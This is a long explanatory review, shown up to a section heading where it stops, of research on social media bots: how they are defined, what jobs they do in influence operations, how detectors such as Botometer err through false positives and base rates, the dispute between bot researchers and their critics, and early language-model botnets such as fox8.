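# Social bots and public debate: what is known about their effects, and whether they are worth studying

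## What social bots do, and what it would mean for them to have an effect

A social bot, or bot, is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Bots post, repost, follow, like and reply on platforms such as X (Twitter until 2023) and Facebook. Many are harmless or useful, but others pose as people and promote a candidate, a product or a stock. Since 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election as US president, politicians, journalists and researchers have blamed bots for swaying votes and spoiling public debate. Researchers have counted bots on a very large scale and described their behaviour closely, but have reported much less about their effects. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a critical review by researchers in the field, calls the task of measuring bots' impact "largely unexplored".

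### Which accounts count as bots

The definition above, which Cresci and colleagues use, is based only on automation. Many researchers use a narrower one. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) gathered eighteen definitions from academic papers and found that they often included bad intentions. *Social Bots* (Kind, Bovenschulte and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, explicitly defines a social bot as a program that feigns a human identity in order to manipulate. Such a definition is hard to apply. The same paper reported that, with few exceptions, nobody could trace who had launched a given bot, and it is hard to sort accounts by the purposes of owners who can't be found, whereas automation leaves traces in an account's behaviour.

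If bots are defined by automation, a count of bots will include accounts that manipulate nobody. Suppose a news agency sets up an X account that automatically posts each headline as it appears. The account carries the agency's name and deceives nobody, but it is still a bot. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, two critics of bot research, labelled accounts like this one as human in a 2022 study. Cresci and colleagues objected, rightly, it seems, that this is an unfair way to test bot detectors, programs that estimate from an account's profile, posts, timing or contacts how likely it is to be automated. If a detector is designed to find automation and flags the feed, a tester who calls the feed human will record a false positive (a human account that the detector labels a bot), even though the program did its job.

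Researchers use the term "cyborgs" for accounts that are only partly automated. Software does the routine posting, and a person steps in when needed, for instance to answer a question that would otherwise reveal the automation. Cresci and colleagues count these accounts as bots. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, counts only accounts "predominantly controlled by software", which excludes some cyborgs. MediaWell, the Social Science Research Council's research review, cites such differences in definition as a reason findings from different projects are hard to compare.

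A troll here means a person who posts under a false identity, often for pay, and doesn't need automation. Paid influencers are real people with real followings who take money to pass on a message. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort to shape public debate. It can combine bots, trolls, influencers and fake news sites, and it is easy to call the whole operation "Russian bots". That label is sometimes wrong. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories about the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, usually works through influencers, as the Clemson University researchers Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill explained to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Any success it has had is therefore evidence about the effects of influencers rather than bots.

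### The jobs

The simplest thing a bot can do is raise a count. A fake follower does this without having to post anything. Ng and Carley write that during the Arab uprisings of 2011, operators used bots to raise politicians' follower counts and make them look popular. Bots can also inflate view counts. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Some of the posts were AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts or Cher appeared to attack the Democrats. A month earlier, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) had described 16 similar videos carrying the CNN logo and linked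 them to a bot network called Matryoshka.

In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta gives the usual reasons for faking likes and shares: they make a position look better supported than it is, and they can crowd out real discussion. A high count may also lead a platform's ranking software to show the post to more people.

Reposting is slightly more complicated, because the bot has to find something to repost. It need not be malicious. False accusations circulated widely on Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) attributes this mostly to bots that automatically retweeted posts without checking them.

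Flooding is the opposite of amplification. The operator fills a hashtag that opponents are using with distracting, inflammatory or banal posts until nobody can follow the discussion. Kind and colleagues list this as one of the three main political uses of bots, along with spreading propaganda and faking followers. Ferrara and colleagues describe a Syrian network, active on Twitter for 35 weeks, whose operators seem to have made little attempt to pass the bots off as human. The bots drew attention to irrelevant material, which did not require them to seem human.

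Replying and conversing are the most demanding tasks for a bot. A simple reply bot responds to a keyword (such as "refugees", an example from Kind and colleagues) with a stock picture or a retweet. Most bots could not hold a conversation until recently. This ability distinguishes language-model bots, whose posts and replies come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Bots can also influence other automated systems. In 2014 a bot campaign created the appearance of a lively discussion about Cynk, a little-known technology company. Automatic trading programs detected the discussion and bought the shares, and according to Ferrara and colleagues, the company's market value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion, before trading stopped. Effects on public debate are harder to trace, because voters read many things over many months and then vote in secret, whereas a trading program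 responds to a signal within moments and its purchases are recorded.

### From the first warnings to language models

Researchers noticed political bots some years before the public did. During the 2010 US midterm elections, operators used bots to praise some candidates and smear others, with thousands of tweets linking to fake news sites. A similar case occurred around a special election in Massachusetts the same year. In 2011 a team led by James Caverlee at Texas A&M University set a trap for bots by creating Twitter accounts that posted gibberish that no human would want to read. Thousands of accounts followed them, and inspection showed that these were bots following strangers indiscriminately to build up their contacts.

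Ferrara and colleagues brought such cases together in what became the best-known early warning, writing that political bots "could endanger democracy by influencing the outcome of elections". Their cases showed that somebody had deployed bots in an election, but the possible effect on the result was inferred from what bots seemed able to do.

Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets about the US presidential campaign from the five weeks up to 21 October 2016 and ran a detector over the 50,000 most active accounts. It classified 7,183 of them as likely bots, and those accounts had produced about 2.3 million of the tweets. Figures like these, along with two election results that few commentators had expected, made bots a concern for governments. In January 2017 the German parliament held a public hearing on them, with a federal election due that autumn. Kind and colleagues prepared the background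 paper from the literature and 25 interviews with experts, whose estimates of the future danger ranged from marginal to corrosive of democratic society. The interviewees and the press repeatedly cited the same three examples, Ukraine, Brexit and Trump. The paper concluded that no study had yet firmly proved that bots had any effect on political opinion, and that claims about their effects rested mostly on assumption. Researchers estimated the effect on the 2016 votes only later.

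At that time simple bots still dominated. Ferrara noted in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could already write short posts that looked genuine. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes bots that adjust their wording and behaviour as they go to pass as people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI agents to work together and imitate the social dynamics of a human crowd. They add that the ultimate impact of such swarms is "not predetermined". Like the 2015 case, this one reasons from what the technology can do to what it may bring about. The technology can now do far more, but the last step, showing that it has those effects, is still missing.

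### Effort, exposure, effect

The "3E" model from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, separates three steps: effort (the resources and actions that go into an operation), exposure (people seeing the material) and effect (whatever changes as a result). Most of what the public hears about bots concerns effort.

In August 2026, for example, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected of being Chinese. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that only 200 of these were posting about American AI and energy policy, the topic that had made the announcement news. She compares this with a case from 2022, when Twitter gave researchers the posts of six inauthentic networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's US midterms. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%)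 received no likes.

This is good evidence that the operation failed to catch on, though likes are an imperfect guide to exposure. People read many posts without liking them, so some of those 592,333 tweets had readers. Engagement figures can also overstate exposure. If an operator's bots "watch" a video 50,000 times, the counter shows 50,000 views, and a careless analyst will record the operator's effort as exposure. CREST considers the reach and engagement figures in most reports on covert operations, which come from marketing, "highly limited and likely misleading".

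Bots can also reach voters indirectly. A post that only forty people see can reach many more if one of them is a newspaper editor who publishes the story. Kind and colleagues thought that manipulation mattered most when a journalist or politician picked up a false story from social media and so gave it credibility.

Effects themselves come in several sorts, and an operation may achieve one without the others.

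The easiest effect to observe is on what people talk about. Warren and Linvill studied eleven stories invented by Storm-1516, including Zelenskyy's supposed purchase of a Bugatti and his wife's supposed million-dollar trip to Cartier. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, so a count of posts containing both words tracks the story closely. They told Jackson and Hendrix that in the week after its release, a story made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X. They did not claim that the stories changed anyone's mind about him, and they think the operation was mostly not trying to.

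Bots might also affect the tone of debate. The experts whom Kind and colleagues interviewed feared that bots would make extreme opinions more prominent and push moderate ones to the margins, which could make discussion nastier even if no participant's views changed. If bots do change people's beliefs, they may still not change their votes. Someone who has always voted against a candidate and now dislikes her more will still vote against her. Kind and colleagues thought bots could influence an election result only under certain conditions, such as a close race, and that bots could not create those conditions.

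Unlike the other effects, a loss of trust can occur without any exposure to bots. A person who reads every week that bots are everywhere may come to doubt the strangers she argues with online, or the election result.

CREST distinguishes acute effects, which are tied to a particular event, from chronic effects, which build up through repetition. It considers chronic effects especially hard to estimate. A study that covers the six weeks before an election is unlikely to detect them.

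### The missing comparison

The effect of bots is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating what would have happened, known as the counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the 2016 election without bots. Researchers instead have to use a comparison group, which can be the same community at an earlier date, similar people who saw no bots, or, best of all, a group chosen at random by an experimenter.

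For a few days in October 2026, many people believed that somebody had switched the bots off. Ukrainian drones had struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, and posts on X soon claimed that supporters of the German party AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK had fallen silent online because Russians had been running the accounts. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the evidence for these claims. The chart that people cited most often tracked traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mostly from the program that indexes web pages for its search engine, and had nothing to do with social media accounts. The AfD communities published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than the 42,040 they had published a week before. Over the previous eleven weeks, the Sunday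 figure had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Those earlier Sundays stand in for the counterfactual, which is how much the communities would have posted without the strikes, and they show that a 4% fall is within the usual variation.

The Clemson study uses the same method, since "Cartier" and "Zelenskyy" rarely appeared together before the Russian operation linked them. The comparison is very strong evidence that the operation got people to mention Cartier, but weaker evidence that it changed the subject they were discussing. Without the Cartier story, some of the people who shared it might have shared another story about corruption in Kyiv. In that case, the operation would have changed the details of the conversation more than its general direction.

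Comparisons with an earlier period or with another group are open to confounding, in which a third factor drives both the bot activity and the outcome, so the two move together even though neither causes the other. Two days before the second round of the 2017 French presidential election, a campaign called MacronLeaks began to spread quickly on Twitter, using leaked material to try to smear Emmanuel Macron. Ferrara found that bursts of posts from bots often came slightly before bursts from humans, and took this as a sign that bots can set off cascades of disinformation. That may be true, but the leak was news and had already been spreading on other platforms. If bots and people were both reacting to it, the bots would still have posted first, because software reposts faster than people do.

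Bots also gather around topics that people are already arguing about. Ng and Carley ran a bot detector over data on some 200 million users across seven events and found that bots made up about 20% of users on average, and 43% in the data on the 2020 US election. A heated campaign attracts bot operators, and it also makes people angry and divided. Anyone comparing heated topics with quiet ones would therefore find more bots and more anger in the heated ones, even if the bots influenced nobody.

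For the same reason, the share of posts that come from bots does not measure their effect. Pew Research Center (2018) estimated that suspected bots posted 66% of the tweeted links to popular news and current events sites. That figure includes every harmless headline feed the detector flagged, along with any humans it flagged by mistake, and it counts links whether or not anyone saw them. Most importantly, it includes no comparison with what would have happened without those accounts. People might have read different news, less news, or exactly the same news through other links, and the 66% figure is compatible with all three.

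### A thousand voters

A small calculation shows how the steps fit together. Take an election with 10 million voters and two candidates. Suppose that 20% of the voters use a certain platform, that 10% of those see at least one post from a bot, and that 0.5% of the people who see one switch to the bots' candidate and would not have done so otherwise. Then

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 1,000 voters.

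If 1,000 voters switch from one candidate to the other in an election with 10 million votes cast, the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.02% of the total. That would overturn a result decided by 1,500 votes but not one decided by 50,000.

The numbers are invented, and the answer is no more reliable than they are. Because the answer is their product, doubling any one of them doubles it, and modest errors in the same direction soon compound into an enormous one.

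| Case | Use the platform | See a bot's post | Switch because of it | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Platform twice as popular | 40% | 10% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Five times the exposure | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| A tenth of the persuasion | 20% | 10% | 0.05% | 100 | 200 |
| Everything low | 10% | 2% | 0.05% | 10 | 20 |
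| Everything high | 40% | 50% | 2% | 40,000 | 80,000 |

None of the percentages in the table is obviously absurd, yet the last two rows differ by a factor of 4,000. This is roughly why intelligent people can disagree about whether the same bots are a nuisance or a threat to democracy.

The 0.5% must be a net figure. If a further 0.3% of those exposed are so irritated by the bots that they switch the other way, the net rate is 0.2%, and the margin changes by 800 votes instead of 2,000. If the bots persuade a voter to stay at home rather than switch sides, the margin changes by one vote instead of two. The fake celebrity videos of 2026 urged people not to vote for Democrats, which viewers could do by switching sides or by staying at home.

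Some of the inputs are easier to measure than others. Surveys give a decent estimate of how many voters use a platform. If the company shared the platform's logs, researchers could count how many of those voters saw a post from a given account. The switching rate is harder to estimate because it is the only percentage that depends on what voters would have done otherwise, and because it is very small at the levels in the table.

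Suppose a researcher surveys 2,000 voters who use the platform. About 200 of them will have seen a bot's post, and at a rate of 0.5%, one will have switched because of it. If 5% of voters change sides during any campaign for ordinary reasons, about ten of those 200 would have switched anyway, give or take about six by chance, so one more would not be noticeable. The smallest effect that a survey of this size would probably find, called the minimum detectable effect, is about 5 percentage points, ten times the effect in the example. The survey would almost certainly find no effect (a null result). That would be a sound reason to reject the claim that bots had won over one in ten of the people who saw them, but it would not rule out the 2,000 votes in the example.

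## How well bots can be identified, and what the errors do to the evidence

The calculation with a thousand voters assumed that researchers could tell which posts came from bots, but they rarely know this for certain. Operators hide their bots, and platforms keep their detection methods secret, so most large studies begin by running a bot detector over a list of accounts. Any mistakes the detector makes affect the rest of the study.

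### From labelled accounts to a yes or no

To identify bots, most social scientists have used Botometer, a detector for Twitter from Indiana University. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, which went online in May 2014. By 2022 Botometer was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial by members of the tool's team.

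Botometer is a supervised detector, which means it learns from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Some of the labels come from people who inspected the accounts one by one. Others come from shortcuts that count followers bought from a vendor as bots and celebrities as humans. Software then turns each account into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, such as the account's age, the length of its name, the timing of its posts and the number of adjectives in them. A learning algorithm uses the labels and features to derive a large set of decision rules, known as a random forest. For example, one rule might test whether an account is less than 100 days old and, if so, whether it posts more than 80 times a day.

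To score a new account, Botometer fetches the account's 200 latest tweets and other people's tweets that mention it, computes the same features and applies the rules. Each rule counts as one vote for "bot" or "human", and the votes produce a score between 0 and 1. The fourth version, released in 2020, has a separate forest for each type of bot in the training data and combines their results.

An account with a score of 0.7 looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To turn a score into a probability, researchers also need to know how common bots are, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

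Most studies need to classify each account as a bot or not, so researchers pick a threshold and count every account that scores above it as a bot. The usual choice is 0.5, but published studies have used anything from 0.43 to 0.8, and the choice can reverse a finding. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with 0.7 the result was the opposite. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts with scores around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts with scores close to 1.

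Group methods instead look for coordination between accounts, because one operator usually runs many of them. A simple version counts how often each pair of accounts reposted the same message within, say, ten seconds of each other. Unrelated accounts will sometimes do this by chance, so the researcher sets a threshold that they would rarely exceed, links the pairs that do exceed it, and looks for dense clusters of links. A bot that looks human when examined alone can still appear in such a cluster.

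These methods usually need no labelled examples, but each finds only the behaviour it was designed to find. A search for synchronised reposting, for example, will miss fake followers that never post. Coordinated accounts are also not necessarily automated. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out that simultaneous bursts of activity can come from scheduling software or from human trolls working together. This ambiguity is a problem for researchers counting bots, though it hardly matters to those looking for influence operations.

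### Ten thousand accounts

Suppose a researcher has a list of 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans. It flags 450 of the 500 bots and 950 of the 9,500 humans, or 1,400 accounts in total. The researcher therefore reports that 14% of the accounts are bots, nearly three times the true figure, and about two-thirds of the flagged accounts are human.

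When the base rate (the share of accounts that are bots) is very low, a detector that catches nearly all of the bots can still flag more humans than bots, even if it mislabels only a small percentage of the humans.

| True share of bots | Accounts flagged | Reported share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 1,400 | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 26% | 69% |
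| 50% | 5,000 | 50% | 90% |

With this detector, a platform without a single bot would seem to be 10% bots.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. If *p* is the true share and *m* the reported share, then

*m* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = (*m* − 0.1) / 0.8.

Researchers can correct a reported 14% to the true 5% if they know the error rates for the accounts under study. The only way to learn those rates is to check a sample of the accounts by hand. Error rates measured on the developers' own training data may be much too low.

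In the last row of the table, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the reported share is correct even though 1,000 of the labels are wrong. Pew Research Center relied on similar cancellation when it estimated that suspected bots had posted 66% of tweeted links to popular sites. It said it had chosen its threshold to get a good average estimate, not to judge individual accounts, and that it expected some false positives. This approach is legitimate, but a threshold that balances the errors in one group of accounts will not balance them in a group with far fewer bots.

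The same arithmetic affects the best-known dispute about bot numbers. In 2022, while Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter, the company said bots made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, and Musk said the share was much higher. Outsiders couldn't check, because Twitter chose which users to count and used internal data to judge them. Academics had earlier estimated that 9 to 15% of active accounts were automated, a figure that First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing* passed on to journalists. That estimate is weak evidence for Musk's claim, because it describes a different set of users from Twitter's figure, and because an outsider with the detector in the example would have reported 14% even if the true share had been exactly 5%.

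### What happened when people checked the labels

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts belonged mostly to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots were mostly accounts openly identified as bots. The study also included a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. The researchers collected Botometer scores for all 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

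A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.85 across all the accounts they tested and about 0.77 when the humans were German politicians.

They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, which they took to be the share on Twitter, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the detector missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the detector missed about 90% of the bots. Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the main group of self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians crossed the threshold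 at least once, so the number of "bots" in a study could depend on the day the researcher collected the data.

This was the third version of Botometer, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that the fourth performs better. But bots that announce themselves should be easier to find than bots whose operators hide them.

Different detectors also disagree. In 2021 Franziska Martini and colleagues compared three detection methods on five political discussions. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as significant disagreement. Martini's co-authors included Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, whose earlier estimate for Germany had become the critics' main target.

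Keller and Klinger ran Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties and reported that the share of bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. That would have meant about 83,000 bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated the measurement in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, and Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%. It is hard to believe that half of the followers were bots. Part of the jump may come from changes to Botometer, since Yang and colleagues warn that results from different versions are usually not comparable.

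Gallwitz and Kreil took every 2,500th account from the flagged list and examined all 109 by hand, looking at posting times, the apps used and conversations with other people. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Botometer gave nearly the maximum score to any new account with a single tweet, and it often flagged accounts that had not tweeted for months.

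They went too far in concluding that the best guess for the number of bots following German parties was zero. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, had been bots, a sample of 109 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. They also did not check the followers that Botometer had classed as human. But the sample is strong evidence that nearly all the flags were wrong, which is enough to discredit the original estimate.

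Gallwitz and Kreil's second check used data that Adam Dunn and colleagues shared from their study of vaccine tweets. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of the flagged accounts, found that 11 no longer existed, and judged 116 of the other 121 to be people or organisations posting without automation. Several were doctors and public health specialists. At least two had got onto the list by retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog that contained the word "vaccinations". The remaining five accounts were partly automated but harmless, such as a feed of research jobs.

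Bot detectors do badly in use, yet their developers report near-perfect results. Hays and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training data. They tried to separate bots from humans in eleven commonly used collections of labelled accounts, asking no more than a few yes-or-no questions for each collection. In one of the most popular collections, a single question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", classified 98% of accounts correctly. The human accounts in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the question identified where the accounts had come from, not whether they were automated. In another collection, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, only five points below the best detector.

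A detector that has learned such quirks should fail on accounts from elsewhere, and Hays and colleagues found this. They trained a detector on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. In seven cases out of ten, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on bots and on humans) was between 52% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. It did clearly better in the other three, which shared data or labelling methods with the training collections.

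### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues answered these critics at length. Two of these colleagues, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer, so they had a stake in the answer but also knew the subject unusually well.

They accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot along the way. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled automatic news feeds as human, and that they sometimes left out suspended accounts and sometimes counted them as human. They also object to the treatment of accounts that cross-post through other apps. The criticism is sound, but it makes little difference to the numbers. If all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, then with the five automated ones, 16 of the 132 flagged accounts would have been bots, and 88% of the flags would still have been wrong. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil mention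 about eight accounts that had posted through games or other platforms. If all eight were bots, 93% of the flags would still have been wrong.

Cresci and colleagues also object that public figures are a poor test, since social media teams often run their accounts. This is a good answer to some of the critics' most quotable results, such as Gallwitz and Kreil's earlier report in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* (Tagesspiegel Background) that Botometer flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament. But the objection doesn't explain everything, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found possible automation in only one of them. Most of the rest were inactive. The objection also doesn't apply to the samples of 109 and 121, which came from the flagged accounts in real studies. Gallwitz and Kreil drew those samples because they agreed that lists of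 known humans can't show how a detector performs in the field.

The reply's strongest argument is about scope. The critics tested supervised detectors, and Gallwitz and Kreil tested only Botometer, yet they declared the whole field "fundamentally flawed". Group methods may do better, and tests of Botometer can't show whether they do. But Cresci and colleagues add that researchers had known for years that supervised detectors generalise badly, which concedes the critics' main point about the studies that used these detectors. Many of the most widely quoted figures, including Pew's 66% and Keller and Klinger's 9.9%, came from Botometer.

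Hays and colleagues used trivial rules, each fitted to one collection, to show how little a high score on those collections means. They say explicitly that nobody should use the rules to find bots. The reply misses this argument when it calls it unfair to compare such a rule with a detector built for general use.

Cresci and colleagues have a better answer about the collections themselves. They point out that one operator's bots resemble each other, so any collection of known bots will have quirks, and that nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because most operators hide theirs. This means that the people who compiled the data were not careless, but also that nobody knows how well any detector finds the bots that remain hidden. That is a bigger problem for prevalence estimates than anything in the critics' samples.

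Bot detection can expose particular networks, even if it is a bad way to count all the bots on a platform. Cresci and colleagues cite several cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and others in which platforms' independent removals were consistent with researchers' findings. The second group is more convincing because the platforms were not acting on the researchers' word. These cases are evidence against Gallwitz and Kreil, who wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

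### How wrong labels hide an effect or create one

Detection errors matter even in studies that don't count bots. Suppose that seeing a bot's post lowers people's trust in an election by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and that seeing a human's post has no effect. A study uses the detector from the example above to compare people who saw a post from a flagged account with people who saw one from an unflagged account. Only 32% of the flagged accounts are bots, so only about a third of the first group saw a bot's post. The average difference between the groups shrinks from 6 points to about 1.9. If the study's minimum detectable effect is 3 points, it will probably return a null result, even though the effect on people who saw a bot's post was twice that size.

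That example assumes that the detector's false positives are random. If they aren't, they can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of Twitter arguments about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers examined 500 users by hand and found no bots, but Botometer had flagged 29 of them, many of whom simply tweeted a lot. People who tweet a lot about politics tend to hold strong views, and so do the people who choose to follow them. A researcher who took those 29 for bots could easily find that people "exposed to bots" were more polarised than others, even though the discussion contained no bots.

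Changes over time can be misread in the same way. An election campaign may lead some people to open a Twitter account, follow a party and tweet once. Botometer gave such accounts nearly the maximum score, so the rise from 7.1% to 9.9% in the share of German party followers classified as bots could have come from new human users.

The labels in the training data can also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an account a bot if they disagreed with its opinions. If most of the labellers lean one way politically, a detector trained on their labels may flag more accounts on the other side as bots.

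Many researchers use detectors only to remove suspected bots from their data before they study the humans, but this can remove real people too. In another study that Gallwitz and Kreil describe, on attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, Botometer flagged 68 of 675 accounts. The researchers checked all 68 and found that 67 were human. Had they trusted the detector, they would have removed a tenth of their subjects, and if those people's views on vaccines differed from everyone else's, the results would have been wrong.

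### Less data, and bots that write better

Checking labels by hand requires access to the accounts, which has become much harder to get. In 2023 X ended free access to its data for researchers. Reddit restricted access too, and Meta announced it would close CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Botometer, which needs 200 recent tweets for each account it scores, depended on the access that X withdrew. Bot operators lost much less, because they can run accounts from cheap or virtual phones without using the official data service.

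The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give data to researchers who make a reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes to do so. Cresci and colleagues say these programmes offer far more limited access than researchers had before, and that the application procedures are opaque and demanding. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open but have fewer users.

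Access ended just as language-model bots appeared. The best-documented early case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). They found it because its operator had carelessly let the bots sometimes tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which may begin with a phrase such as "as an AI language model". A search for the phrase found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Many of those accounts could have belonged to people quoting or joking about ChatGPT, so Yang and Menczer narrowed the search to accounts that linked to three suspicious websites, one of them called fox8.news.

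This search would have missed operators who filtered out the refusals, so fox8 is a sample of careless ones. It is still a useful test, because researchers are fairly sure what its accounts were. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) used fox8 to compare programs that judge from a single post whether a machine wrote it. Existing programs had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62, little better than guessing.

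To train a better detector, Trokhymovych and colleagues collected real discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. They had language models imitate particular users, giving the models a description of the user, the thread to reply to and, in half the cases, examples of the user's earlier conversations. Their best detectors reached an AUC of 0.97 on new posts generated the same way, but only 0.72 on the fox8 posts. The drop resembles the one Hays and colleagues found with older detectors. Averaging a detector's scores over many posts from one account improves accuracy, since some of the errors cancel out. But ChatGPT wrote the fox8 posts in its first months, and current models imitate people much better.

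Another approach is to ignore the text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained a detector only on account features such as age, follower numbers and the form of the name. It reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.83 for a detector that used text. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more human, the text-based detector got worse, while the other was unaffected because it never used the posts. The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, however, because the data consisted of 2,432 old Twitter accounts, and 46% of the humans were verified users, compared with 1% of the bots. Few ordinary people had a verified account in those years, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise prominent people, much like the one-question rule that Hays and colleagues found. Katyal also notes that operators can buy old accounts.

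Harder tests would reveal some of these weaknesses. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends training detectors on past elections and testing them on current discussions, and including humans who post as often as bots do. Such tests require new data, but much of the 2026 work still relies on accounts and posts from before 2023.

### Prevalence figures in the 2026 midterms

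Companies that sell social media monitoring also publish bot percentages, and elections help them get news coverage for these figures. Suppose one company reported that 20% of the accounts discussing a Senate race were bots. If its detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of humans, the formula above gives a true share of about 17%. If both rates are 90%, the true share is 12.5%. If both are 80%, the true share is zero, because false positives alone would produce the reported 20%.

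Readers cannot choose between these answers without knowing the error rates. A company's claim of 95% accuracy does not help much if the company measured it on its own training data. The company also has a commercial reason to find many bots, just as Twitter had one to find few.

The two sides of the academic dispute largely agree on what would make such a figure credible. Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim without a list of the accounts. Cresci and colleagues ask researchers to state their definition, try several thresholds, check a sample of the labels by hand and share the accounts along with the labels. A percentage from the midterms with none of this is very weak evidence about how many bots there were. A report that names a network and shows what links its accounts is much better evidence, because other people can check it.

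Comparisons over time are a partial exception. If the same company had found 14% with the same detector a month before it found 22%, the false positives would largely cancel out in the comparison. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the true share would have risen from 5% to 15%. This holds only if the error rates stayed the same, which is doubtful in the last weeks of a campaign, when many real people begin to post much more than usual.

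## What platform records show about bots' reach and the conversation

Once researchers have a list of suspected bots, even an inaccurate one, they can look up what those accounts posted and how other accounts responded. Platforms record the time of every post, repost, reply and like, and until 2023 Twitter let academics download these records by the million. Most of what is known about bots in real political discussions comes from such records. Researchers have used them to study how widely bots' posts spread and whether the conversation changed after bots joined it. Some of the best-known studies appear to contradict each other on how widely the posts spread.

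### Studies that gave bots a large role

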